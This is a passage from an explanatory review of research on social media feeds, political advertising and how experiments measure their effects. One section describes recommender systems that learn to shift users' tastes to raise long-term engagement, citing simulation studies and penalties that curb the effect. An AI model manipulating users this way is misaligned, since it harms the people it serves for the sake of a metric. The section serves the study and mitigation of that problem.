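The first experiment measured how people behave when the ranking does not respond to them. 432 Americans saw lists of ten articles about the same event in random order. An article was 9% more likely to be clicked than the one just below it, which makes the top article about twice as likely to be clicked as the tenth. People of every stance favoured articles that matched their own. After reading, about half of those on the far left and far right said they would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

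In the second experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed as they clicked. Some rankings counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. The others were fully personalised and strongly rewarded likes and shares. In the shared rankings, articles from centrist outlets rose to an average position of 2.4 out of ten, while articles in the far-right category averaged 7.7. In the personalised rankings for right-leaning readers, centrist outlets' articles averaged 5.5 and those in the far-right category averaged 3.2. Among both left- and right-leaning readers, clicks on the most extreme articles from their own side increased by about 20%, while centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly.

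This is probably because people with strong views like and share more, so a ranking that rewards likes and shares gives them more influence over what moderate readers on the same side see. But the experiment used extreme settings, and it changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so it cannot separate their effects. In the simulations, personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation. The "extreme" categories also included outlets that a news-rating site had labelled just "left" or "right". Each condition had only three rankings per topic, too few for a significance test that treats each ranking as a single observation. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that Facebook's 2018 change strengthened both personalisation and the reward for engagement, but they did not test its effects. They measured what people clicked on and did not ask whether anyone's opinions had changed.

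### The incentive to change users

In these loops, tastes may change as a side effect of ranking. Some AI researchers worry that a recommender could also learn to change people's tastes because doing so increases engagement.

Suppose a feed shows Ana one post per visit. She clicks on 30% of posts when they are varied. If the feed shows only posts about one angry controversy, she clicks on 20% of them during her first ten visits, but then comes to like them and clicks on 60%. Over 100 visits, the varied feed gets 30 clicks and the narrow one gets 2 + 54 = 56. A system trained to win the next click would keep showing varied posts, because switching would lower her click rate at first. A system trained to maximise clicks over all 100 visits would do better by showing only the controversy, even if nobody had intended to change Ana. Similarly, a system rewarded for accurate predictions can score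 higher if people become more predictable.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike argued in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a system trained on immediate results can still have an incentive to change its users if an outer process repeatedly keeps the best-performing versions of the model. Versions that happen to change their users in profitable ways perform better and are kept. They demonstrated this in simple simulated environments, including a toy recommender. A platform that tests several versions for weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement is running a similar process.

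Carroll and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), simulated users whose tastes depended on what they had seen. They trained recommenders for long-term engagement using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its reward over time. These recommenders shifted the simulated users' tastes. Penalising the recommenders for moving tastes outside a range the researchers had defined as safe reduced these shifts. Defining that range is partly a value judgement, because some changes that make people easier to please, such as discovering jazz through recommendations, may be welcome.

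Systems of the kind this argument concerns exist, such as the reinforcement-learning recommender that Google researchers described in use on YouTube in 2019. X's published formula, by contrast, scores the predicted reactions to one post at a time. The evidence that recommenders learn to make people more predictable or easier to please comes from simulations, and no public experiment has shown it in a deployed system. A platform could test for it by randomly assigning some users to a recommender trained on long-term engagement and others to one trained on immediate reactions. After several months, it would show both groups the same unpersonalised posts and compare their choices. It would also need to measure each group's predictability with one fixed model, since predictions can improve simply because the platform has collected more data.

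### Attention and persuasion

Engagement with a post, like a click on an advert, shows that it held someone's attention but is a poor guide to whether they agreed with it. The style that gets politicians attention may even give people a worse impression of them.

In *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, Sui (2026) analysed 16,572 Instagram Reels (short videos) from 200 accounts belonging to candidates for US state legislatures. Many candidates used the informal visual style that predicts higher engagement, but few talked to their followers as friends, the way influencers do. Sui then ran two experiments with AI-generated videos that changed the visual style or the script but kept the candidate's face, voice and message the same. Neither the informal style nor the friendly script made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent.

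The informal style may still suit some candidates. Everyone in the experiments watched one version or the other, but on a real platform the informal version might reach many more people. An unknown candidate might accept seeming slightly less competent in exchange for that reach.

An experiment on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign videos had results consistent with Sui's. *A policy-focused TikTok improved opinions of Kamala Harris* (Petrova, 2026) reports that traditional, policy-focused adverts improved viewers' opinions of Harris, while trendy clips did less for her image but encouraged sharing. *TikToking To Voters?* (Burnley and McSweeney, 2026) examined 680 TikTok videos from the Harris and Trump campaigns and found that relatively few discussed policy, and those that did got less engagement. If both findings hold more widely, a feed that ranks by engagement would tend to give less exposure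 to the videos that do more to improve a candidate's image.

Style can persuade too. Dolan (2025) describes an experiment with "edits", clips of politicians set to dramatic music with filters and effects. Videos that made politicians look attractive or tough led viewers to rate them as more attractive and, in some cases, to like them more, especially Donald Trump. In another experiment, people watched political influencers on TikTok for a week. Their moods changed, but there was no evidence that their opinions did (University of Colorado, 2026).

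### What politicians produce

All these studies examine how posts affect the people who see them. Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, argues that researchers have focused too much on audiences, and that platforms also change politics by changing what politicians produce. Politicians need attention, and platforms show them within minutes how much each post has received. If insults reliably spread further than careful arguments, some politicians will learn to insult people, and those who already enjoy it will gain an advantage over those who don't. The politicians voters choose from could become more hostile while voters' opinions stayed the same. This could help explain why experiments that altered people's feeds have often found little change in attitudes.

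To measure these rewards, Törnberg trained language models to predict a post's engagement from its text, after adjusting for the author's audience size and the time of posting. On X, insults and attacks on people's identity predicted more sharing, while respect, reasoning and nuance predicted less. On Bluesky, neutral and less emotional posts did better. On Mastodon, reasoning, nuance and compassion predicted more sharing. Mastodon has no central recommendation algorithm, yet a post's text still strongly predicted the attention it got. Some of the rewards must therefore come from the audience and its culture, and changing a platform's ranking weights would remove only part of them.

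Törnberg's results describe the incentives but do not show that politicians respond to them. Some political staff say that politicians do. According to an internal Facebook document that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. *How the DNC won the FYP* (Karten, 2026) quotes the lead speechwriter for James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in the 2026 US midterms, as saying, "We wrote speeches for the For You page." But campaign staff may misjudge why their output changed, and politics can become more hostile for many other reasons.

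Researchers could test this by following politicians who post on both X and Bluesky and comparing their posts before and after one of X's dated weight changes. If politicians respond to the weights, their posts on X should move towards the newly rewarded style, while their posts on Bluesky should change less. Campaigns that copy the same posts to both platforms would make the effect look smaller than it is. A cleaner experiment would hide engagement figures from a random half of a group of willing candidates and compare what the two halves then post. Neither test would show whether platforms affect who runs for office or how politicians vote once elected. Studying those effects would require records covering several elections, ideally from places where a platform arrived or changed at different times.

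## How can anyone tell whether a platform changed someone's mind?

Nobody can tell whether a platform changed a particular person's mind. As with the uplift from adverts, researchers can only compare groups of people and estimate an average effect. Comparing people who saw a message with people who didn't is especially misleading on a platform, because the delivery system selected the first group partly for their likelihood of responding.

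In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) measured how misleading it can be to compare users who saw an advert with similar users who did not. They took 663 Facebook advertising experiments, whose control groups gave a good estimate of what each campaign had achieved, and tried to get the same answers from this comparison without using the control groups. They could adjust for more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own prediction of whether the person would act. For outcomes such as purchases, the median uplift was 5% in the experiments, 24% using the better of their two statistical methods, and 64% using the other.

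They blame missing data more than weak statistics. Facebook did not store the details of every auction that determined who saw the advert. Outside researchers have far less data with which to adjust for differences between users. A survey that finds harsher political views among a platform's heavy users is, on its own, weak evidence that the platform caused those views.

### Random assignment and sample size

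Random assignment makes groups comparable on average, but only if researchers compare the groups they originally assigned. Some people in the treatment group will not log in or will ignore their instructions, which researchers call non-compliance. Dropping them would leave an unusually active or obedient treatment group to compare with an ordinary control group. Researchers therefore usually keep everyone and report the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it.

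Suppose researchers ask half of a sample to switch to a chronological feed, and 60% of them do. Afterwards, the group that got the request rates the opposing party 3 points higher on a 0–100 scale than the control group does. The intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. The effect on the people who switched is

3 ÷ 0.60 = 5 points,

provided that the request did nothing to those who ignored it and that nobody in the control group switched. A company deciding whether to suggest the chronological feed to its users would want to know the first figure. The second is closer to what a regulator would need before making that feed compulsory, although people who ignored the request might react differently if they had no choice.

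An experiment also needs enough people, because two random groups will always differ a little by chance. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there was no real effect. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will pass this test when an effect of a given size exists. With two equal groups, 80% power takes about

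n = 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

people in each group, where σ² is the variance of the outcome (its standard deviation squared) and δ is the size of the effect. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors further out for 80% of estimates to get that far.

For a yes/no outcome near 50%, the variance is 0.25, and detecting an effect of 1 percentage point takes about 39,000 people per group. An effect of 0.1 points takes about 3.9 million, because an effect one-tenth the size requires a hundred times as many people. The 0.13-point average effect that Kalla and Broockman estimated for campaign contact would take 2.3 million. If only 60% of people take up the treatment, the sample has to be 2.8 times as large. Attitude scales require fewer people, and 1,570 per group are enough to detect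 an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

The formula also helps interpret null results. A trial with 500 people per group can reliably detect only effects on voting of about 9 percentage points or more, so a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out an effect large enough to decide most close elections.

### Two early experiments on Facebook

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed 60 million adult users a message at the top of their feeds. It had a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button and the profile pictures of up to six friends who had pressed the button. About 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout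 was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw the message with their friends' pictures than among those who saw no message. The message without pictures had no measurable effect on turnout.

Presses of the "I Voted" button would have been a poor substitute for the voting records. Adding the faces raised the share of people who pressed it by 2.08 percentage points, about five times as much as it raised actual voting.

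The experiment included 61 million people, but few of those with usable data were in the control group. Facebook withheld the message from only 1% of people, and the researchers could match only about a tenth of users to voting records, so they probably had records for only about 60,000 people in the control group. The main estimate was 0.39 points, with a standard error of 0.17 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.72. If the true effect were 0.39 points, an experiment like this would find a significant result only about 63% of the time. Significant results from experiments with modest power tend to be too high, because overestimates are more likely to pass the significance test.

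Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and reported the results in *Social influence and political mobilization*. Of the 15.1 million users they matched to voting records, only 10.2 million logged in on election day. The rest could not have seen the message in their feeds, but excluding them would have biased the comparison. Some people in the treatment group also got a notification on their phones, which prompted some of them to log in when they otherwise would not have. As a result, the treatment and control users who logged in differed, including in age. The researchers therefore kept everyone in the analysis and estimated an intention-to-treat effect of 0.24 points, or about 0.35 for those who logged in. The 0.24 estimate was adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010. Without that adjustment it was 0.17 points, with a confidence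 interval that included zero.

In the other famous early experiment, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread through Facebook. For one week in January 2012, they hid some posts with positive words from one group of users and some with negative words from another. They also hid a similar share of posts at random from two control groups. The experiment included 689,003 people. When positive posts were hidden, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. This is an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which the researchers could detect because they had about 155,000 people in each group. They measured only the words people used, and people may write less cheerfully in a gloomier feed without being any sadder.

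The study became notorious because Facebook had not asked the participants for permission. The researchers treated acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent. Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow federal rules on human-subjects research, but that its practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

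### Measuring the effects of adverts

Sales are often harder to study than votes. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A campaign with an estimated return of 20% might have lost 30% or made 70%.

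The effect of adverts on sales is hard to measure because most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a lot. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of a customer's spending was commonly ten times the average. Suppose customers spend $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and the shop keeps half of each sale as profit. If adverts cost 20 cents per person, they break even when they raise sales by 40 cents per person. Detecting an increase of that size takes about 980,000 people per group. A campaign with a 10% return would raise sales by 44 cents, and detecting that 4-cent difference takes about 98 million people per group. This makes it hard to refute either a platform's claims about how well its adverts work or a sceptic's claim that they are a waste of money.

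A/B tests of two adverts have a different problem. The platform randomly assigns which users are eligible for each advert, but the auction still determines which of them see it, so the comparison mixes the effect of the message with the effect of the audience. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give the example of a landscaper who tests one advert about beautiful gardens and another about saving water. The rates below are invented:

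| | Beauty advert | Water advert |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate among nature lovers | 5% | 4% |
| Response rate among craft fans | 2% | 1% |
| Nature lovers' share of the audience | 50% | 90% |
| Overall response rate | 3.5% | 3.7% |

The beauty advert works better with both kinds of people, but the water advert wins the test because the platform showed it mostly to nature lovers. The landscaper sees only the last row. She can use it to choose which advert to keep running on the same platform, but she would be wrong to conclude that saving water is the more persuasive message and print it on flyers.

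In a recruitment campaign that Braun and Schwartz ran for the City of Detroit in 2018, Facebook showed different adverts to different mixes of people. All 14 adverts had the same target audience, but women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the adverts for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw the adverts for patrol officers. The researchers could see this imbalance only because Facebook reported gender; it did not report the finer traits that its system uses. Adding a control group for each advert shows how that advert affected its own audience, but it does not remove the differences between the two audiences.

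Burtch and colleagues looked for such imbalances in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests. The two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 22% of the comparisons of user characteristics, against 0.16% in Lift tests, which compare people with a control group. The imbalance disappeared when advertisers had given both adverts the same restrictive settings, but the researchers found only 20 such tests. Another approach is to reach almost everyone in the audience, so that the algorithm has little choice over who sees each advert. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes an experiment on how comments below an advert affect behaviour, in which the adverts had equal budgets and launched at the same time. The experimenters tried to limit each person to one showing and spent enough to reach nearly the whole audience.

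Academics have often treated A/B tests as if they randomised who saw each advert. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) criticise this mistake in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*. The dispute over adverts matched to people's personalities is partly about the same mistake.

### Choosing a research design

Feeds are also hard to study because researchers outside the platform usually can't change them. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the ways researchers have studied feeds despite this, and finds that methods that give them more control over what people see tend to be less realistic.

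| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | How a particular message affects people who look at it | Whether they would notice it in their own feeds |
| Platform partnership | How changes to the real ranking system affect very large groups | Anything the company declines to test |
| Random assignment to a feed setting | How the platform's existing feeds compare | Which part of the algorithm made the difference |
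| Browser extension | What happens when researchers reorder, hide or label posts | How people respond in the phone app |
| Deactivation | What happens when someone leaves a platform for a few weeks | Which feature of the platform mattered |
| Open-platform experiment | How a feed or app built by researchers works on a live network | How people would behave on a closed platform |

Survey experiments will usually overstate a message's effect in a feed, where many people scroll past it. Experiments run in partnership with a platform are more realistic. In the best-known one, Meta and outside academics tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. But company staff have to make the changes, and Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe these partnerships as rare and highly selective.

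X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, which allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) to run an experiment without the company's help. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other. This switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, and the two effects may not be equal and opposite. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* explains that earlier experiments only switched the algorithm off, so they could not show whether it had already shaped people's views. If an algorithm has led someone to follow fifty partisan accounts, for example, those accounts will still fill the chronological feed. However, the feed people used before the experiment was not randomly assigned, so those who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from everyone else.

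Browser extensions allow finer changes. In one experiment that Allen and Tucker discuss in *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, a language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, and an extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 American X users for ten days. They see extensions as a middle ground between laboratory studies and partnerships with platforms. But people willing to install an extension may be unusual, and it can break when the platform updates its site.

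Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose running experiments on open platforms. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, apps and moderation labels, so researchers could randomly assign volunteers to different versions and record how the volunteers behave. The volunteers would know they were in a study and could give proper consent. However, these experiments require a lot of technical skill, and Bluesky's users may not resemble Instagram's.

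### What short experiments miss

Observational studies often link social media to worrying outcomes, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, note that reviewers usually give more weight to the trials and often conclude that the concerns are overstated. But a typical trial changes individual users' experience for a few weeks. It can measure the effect of that change correctly and still provide little evidence about what happens when a whole society uses a platform for years. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes this argument about teenagers' mental health, and most of it applies to political beliefs too.

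A short trial will underestimate effects that build up over years. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment that encouraged people to follow new accounts for four months, therefore probably underestimates creators' influence on their long-term followers. A short trial will overestimate effects that fade, such as those of the early campaign contact that Kalla and Broockman found had worn off by election day. Felton also points out that most trials ask existing users to quit, while the concern is how joining affected them. If years of use have left someone with lasting habits, three weeks away may not undo them, and the trial will then understate the effect of joining.

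Influence can also spread between users. Let Y(own, others) be a person's chance of voting, where 1 means that the person, or everyone else, got a message and 0 means that they did not. The effect of sending the message to everybody is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0).

In Facebook's voting experiments, nearly all users got the message, so comparing the groups measured only Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), the effect of getting the message when other people get it too. This leaves out Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), the effect of other people's messages on someone who got none. Jones and colleagues estimated that part separately and found that each close friend in the group that got a banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points. People had about five close friends, so if these effects simply add up, sending the message to everyone raised turnout among these users by 0.24 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.74 points, about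 three times the direct effect of 0.24 points.

A trial that doesn't account for effects spreading between people underestimates the total effect when people influence each other in the same direction, as they did here, but can overestimate it when they compete. For example, boosting one candidate's posts may draw attention away from her rivals, but boosting every candidate's posts cannot give them all a larger share of attention.

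When a platform changes what people produce, the changes reach a trial's treatment and control groups alike. If feeds make politicians more insulting, as Törnberg argues they can, people who have left the platform will still hear the insults on the news. The effect cancels out when researchers compare the groups. A trial would therefore understate the harm if content gets worse and overstate it if content improves, which Felton thinks could happen if widespread use puts pressure on companies to remove harmful posts.

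Researchers can capture some of the influence that spreads between people by randomising whole schools or towns, but this reduces statistical power because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. To match the power of a trial that randomises individuals, the sample must be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large, where m is the number of participants per town and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between towns. With 1,000 participants per town and a ρ of 0.01, the trial needs about 11 times as many participants. Even a trial that large would not change national news or how politicians campaign. To study those, researchers have to compare countries or periods, where other differences are hard to rule out. Felton suggests combining several kinds of imperfect evidence.

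## Do political adverts on platforms change votes?

Digital adverts grew from 2–3% of American political advertising spending in 2016 to 18%, or $1.6 billion, in 2020. The two largest experiments on their effects took place during the 2020 presidential election. One measured turnout and vote choice, the other only turnout, and neither detected an average effect. The results make the sweeping influence that some commentators feared unlikely, but they don't rule out effects large enough to decide a close state.

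### Six weeks without political adverts

In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) took political adverts away from people, whereas most experiments show people extra adverts from one campaign. The study was part of Meta's 2020 partnership with outside academics. Meta paid for the research but could not block publication.

The experiment ran from 24 September to 3 November and included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. On Facebook, Meta removed every political advert from the feeds of about 8,700 people. For another 8,700, it removed only list-targeted adverts, which advertisers target using data they supply. The remaining 19,500 people kept their usual adverts. On Instagram, the researchers tested only complete removal. Other adverts replaced the removed ones, and the volunteers did not know the study was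 about advertising. People in Facebook's control group saw an average of 23 political adverts a week, counting repeats, though half the group saw about nine or fewer.

The researchers chose nine main outcomes in advance. They measured political knowledge, participation (such as protesting or donating), engagement with political posts, belief that elections are fair, opinion of Trump, turnout and vote choice. They also measured how closely people's opinions matched their party's, and affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. None of the effects was statistically significant after they adjusted for testing so many outcomes. These are some of the results for people who saw no political adverts on Facebook:

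| Outcome | Effect of removing the adverts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Political knowledge | −0.010 SD | −0.050 to 0.031 |
| Affective polarization | −0.002 SD | −0.037 to 0.032 |
| Opinion of Trump | 0.002 SD | −0.014 to 0.017 |
| Turnout, as people reported it | −1.2 points | −2.7 to 0.2 |
| Trump's lead over Biden | 0.5 points | −1.5 to 2.6 |

The intervals for attitudes are narrow compared with, for example, the gap of 0.67 standard deviations in political knowledge between college graduates and other people. The intervals for voting are much wider than the article's wording suggests. It gives limits of 0.0069 and 0.027 "percentage points" for turnout and vote choice, but it measures both outcomes as proportions, so the limits are 0.69 and 2.7 points. The turnout limit covers only how much removing the adverts could plausibly have raised turnout. The adverts themselves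 might have raised it by as much as 2.7 points.

The estimate from voting records was in the opposite direction. Among Democrats and Republicans, turnout was an estimated 0.9 points lower with the adverts than without them (interval −3.2 to 1.3). Neither estimate differs reliably from zero, and together they give no reason to think that the adverts raised or lowered turnout.

Allcott and colleagues think one apparent effect was probably due to chance. When Meta removed only the list-targeted adverts, Trump's lead rose by 2.7 points, which would have been statistically significant if it had been the only test. But about 90% of presidential adverts were list-targeted, so removing all political adverts should have had a similar effect, and it did not. The change also came mostly from people who would have seen relatively few adverts, and people's opinion of Trump did not change along with their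 votes.

### Who saw the adverts, and what they asked for

The lack of persuasion is less surprising given what the adverts were for and who saw them. Of the presidential adverts that the control group on Facebook saw, 46% were meant to raise donations, 26% to persuade, 17% to collect information about users, such as contact details, and 5.5% to sell merchandise. Democrats and Republicans mainly saw their own side's adverts, and undecided voters saw fewer political adverts than people who had made up their minds.

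About 62% of all political adverts shown on Facebook were list-targeted. Advertisers used lists of people for 54%, records of visits to their websites for 25% and lookalike audiences for 20%, and some adverts used more than one method. Campaigns used their lists more often to exclude people than to reach them. Of the presidential adverts shown, 78% excluded people on a list and 35% selected them. German parties used exclusion similarly in 2021. One plausible purpose is to avoid asking recent donors again, but the campaigns' reasons cannot be determined from these figures.

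This differs from what a campaign would do in the model in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025), where people vote only if their preference for one candidate outweighs the effort of voting. An advert prompts them to think about what they want, which can strengthen or weaken that preference.

Suppose Ryan prefers candidate B with a strength of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Candidate A shows him an advert. There is an 80% chance that his preference for B rises to 0.64 and a 20% chance that it falls to 0.45, so on average it stays the same. If most people find voting easy, Ryan was probably going to vote anyway, so a stronger preference can hardly make him more likely to vote, while doubts might keep him at home. Under one of the paper's assumptions about how hard different people find voting, his chance of voting for B falls from 93.6% to 92.9%. Candidate A therefore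 gains by advertising to B's supporters. If most people found voting hard, the result would reverse, and candidates would do better to advertise to their own supporters.

Eldar and Hidir cite estimates that low voting costs are more common, which would make the other side's supporters the better target. They caution that this does not directly predict what happens in real elections. The candidates in their model care only about votes, whereas real campaigns also need money, which comes from supporters. Reaching the other side can also cost more, as Ali and colleagues found when they advertised for Sanders and Trump. In 2020, persuasion was the most common aim of the presidential adverts that did reach the other party's supporters.

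Swiss parties also reached different groups. *The Direct Democracy Paradox* (Capozzi, 2025) analysed about 34,600 political adverts that ran on Meta's platforms from 2021 to 2025 and were shown about 560 million times. The odds that a viewer was male were 36% higher for adverts from the right-wing Swiss People's Party than for other adverts. The Greens reached more women and were the only party to reach many people aged 18 to 24. Before the 2023 federal election, the parties mostly advertised on different issues. Only the People's Party advertised heavily on immigration, while the Social Democrats and Greens ran most of the adverts on climate. Meta's public archive does not show how much of the difference in audiences came from the parties' choices and how much from Meta's delivery system.

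### Eight months of adverts against Trump

One objection to field experiments is that they test too little advertising. The pollster Mark Mellman compared them to feeding people a single potato chip and then checking their health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested much more advertising. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on adverts against Trump and for Biden in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. It targeted people whose scores suggested that they might vote for either candidate and might not vote at all. These people tended to know little about politics.

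Acronym withheld its adverts from a random group of voters. The researchers compared turnout among 287,735 of these voters with turnout among 1.7 million people Acronym had tried to reach. Facebook could match only about 60% of the target group to accounts, but the matched people saw an average of 754 adverts each. Many of the adverts promoted news articles, and people clicked on these about 1% of the times they appeared on Facebook.

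Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the group Acronym had targeted, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. This average may combine two opposite effects. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference of 0.7 points was only modestly statistically significant (p = 0.036). The researchers had planned to compare people by party registration, which was missing for 72% of the people in the study. They switched to scores for Trump support after seeing early voting data but before seeing the final turnout.

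Eldar and Hidir's model would predict the fall in turnout among Trump leaners if voting is easy for most people, but not the rise among Biden leaners. In the model, an advert makes a candidate's own supporters slightly less likely to vote. However, the model's adverts only prompt reflection, whereas Acronym's argued for one side.

The experiment measured turnout, so it could not show whether the adverts changed anyone's choice of candidate, which was their main purpose. Someone certain to vote who switched from Trump to Biden would not affect turnout. The analysis also left out people over 55, because Acronym had lost some records of whom it had assigned to the target group.

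### The cost of a vote

Acronym targeted 3,322,027 people. If the cost and the effect were the same throughout this group as among the people in the experiment, each additional voter who leaned towards Biden cost

$8,900,000 ÷ 3,322,027 = $2.68 per targeted person

$2.68 ÷ 0.004 = $670.

The estimate of 0.4 points has a standard error of about 0.2, so each additional voter could plausibly have cost as little as $340, or there might have been no additional voters. For the target group as a whole, the best estimate is that turnout did not rise. Even at the top of that estimate's interval, each additional voter would have cost about $1,600.

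Not every additional voter would choose Biden. People in the Biden-leaning group had Trump support scores between 30 and 40, meaning that roughly 35% of them preferred Trump. If the new voters were typical of the group, 100 of them would add about 65 votes for Biden and 35 for Trump, increasing Biden's lead by 30 votes at about $2,200 each. The cost per vote of lead would be lower if the adverts mainly brought out people who preferred Biden, or if they also persuaded people to switch to him.

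The removal experiment suggests a much lower price, but the estimate is also very uncertain. Removing everyone's adverts could hide their effects if Democratic adverts won as many votes for Biden as Republican adverts won for Trump. Because people saw mainly their own party's adverts, Allcott and colleagues could estimate the effect on each party's supporters separately and then combine the results. They estimate that the adverts gained a party's candidate 2.0 net votes for every 100 of its supporters on Facebook, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. A net vote is a one-vote gain in a candidate's lead, so a person who switches sides counts as two.

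On average, these people each saw 55 more presidential adverts for their own side than for the other, at a cost of about $1.39 per person. Dividing that by 0.020 net votes per person gives about $70 per net vote. The interval runs from $33 per net vote to no net votes gained, however much is spent. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) estimated that television adverts cost $170 per vote.

The effect on votes was therefore too small or too uncertain to detect, but the adverts could still have been good value for money. Their effect on donations was similarly uncertain. The best estimate is that the adverts raised 96 cents per person, less than they cost, but the interval extends to $3.07. At that level, donations alone would have paid for the adverts twice over. Lewis and Rao had the same difficulty telling whether retail adverts paid for themselves.

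### Where adverts might matter more

A small effect can decide a very close race. Biden won Arizona in 2020 by 10,457 votes. Adverts could have produced that margin for about $730,000 at $70 per net vote, or $23 million at $2,200. Either price would eventually rise, because people tire of adverts and rival campaigns can respond. But neither experiment rules out that adverts on platforms could decide a state this close.

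Adverts may also do more for candidates whom voters barely know. By late 2020, nearly everyone had an opinion of Trump, but people may know little about the candidates in a primary or a local election. A primary also lacks party labels, as do the ballot measures on which Kalla and Broockman found larger effects. Allcott and colleagues put the results of earlier online advertising experiments on the same scale as their own:

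| Election | Net votes per 1,000 adverts shown | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Berlin state election, 2016 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| US House of Representatives, Florida, 2018 | −0.38 | 7.96 |
| Mexican municipal elections, 2018 | 23.1 | 14.2 |

Most of the estimates for smaller elections are higher than the presidential estimate, but all of them are within two standard errors of zero. The average for the five smaller contests, giving more weight to the more precise estimates, is about 0.9 net votes per 1,000 adverts, with an interval from just below zero to 1.8. This is weak evidence of an effect and does not establish that adverts work better in these elections.

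The Mexican estimate is about 65 times the American presidential one. The Mexican adverts told people how incumbents had performed, which may be more useful to a voter than another appeal from a familiar party. However, the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be far smaller. It mainly shows that results from American presidential elections may not apply elsewhere.

Everyone in the removal experiment could see political adverts until late September, so it could not detect any effect that earlier adverts had already had on their opinions. Acronym's campaign began in March, which makes it a better test of early advertising, but only for turnout. The difference between Biden and Trump leaners was larger in early voting, at 1.0 points, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. The effects of early adverts can also wear off. Gerber and colleagues (2011) found that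 television adverts in a race for governor had large effects that soon faded.

Some studies without random assignment have also found effects. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that candidates who advertised more on television won a larger share of the vote, while overall turnout stayed the same. Liberini and colleagues (2020) concluded that microtargeted adverts on Facebook affected turnout in the 2016 presidential election. The 2020 experiments make large effects in a similar election less likely, but they do not refute either result.

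Fundraising adverts could influence an election without persuading anyone who sees them. If a supporter donates $20, the campaign may spend it on television adverts or doorstep visits that reach both the treatment and control groups, so the removal experiment would miss the effect. The experiment also did not test whether tailoring the message helps, or whether targeting makes a given advert more effective, which would require showing the same advert to targeted and untargeted audiences.

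### AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns now make some of their adverts with AI. By early September 2026, political advertisers had spent at least $80 million on 164 adverts "generated or enhanced" with AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). By mid-October, they had spent $137 million on 220 adverts, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI videos did not disclose their use of AI.

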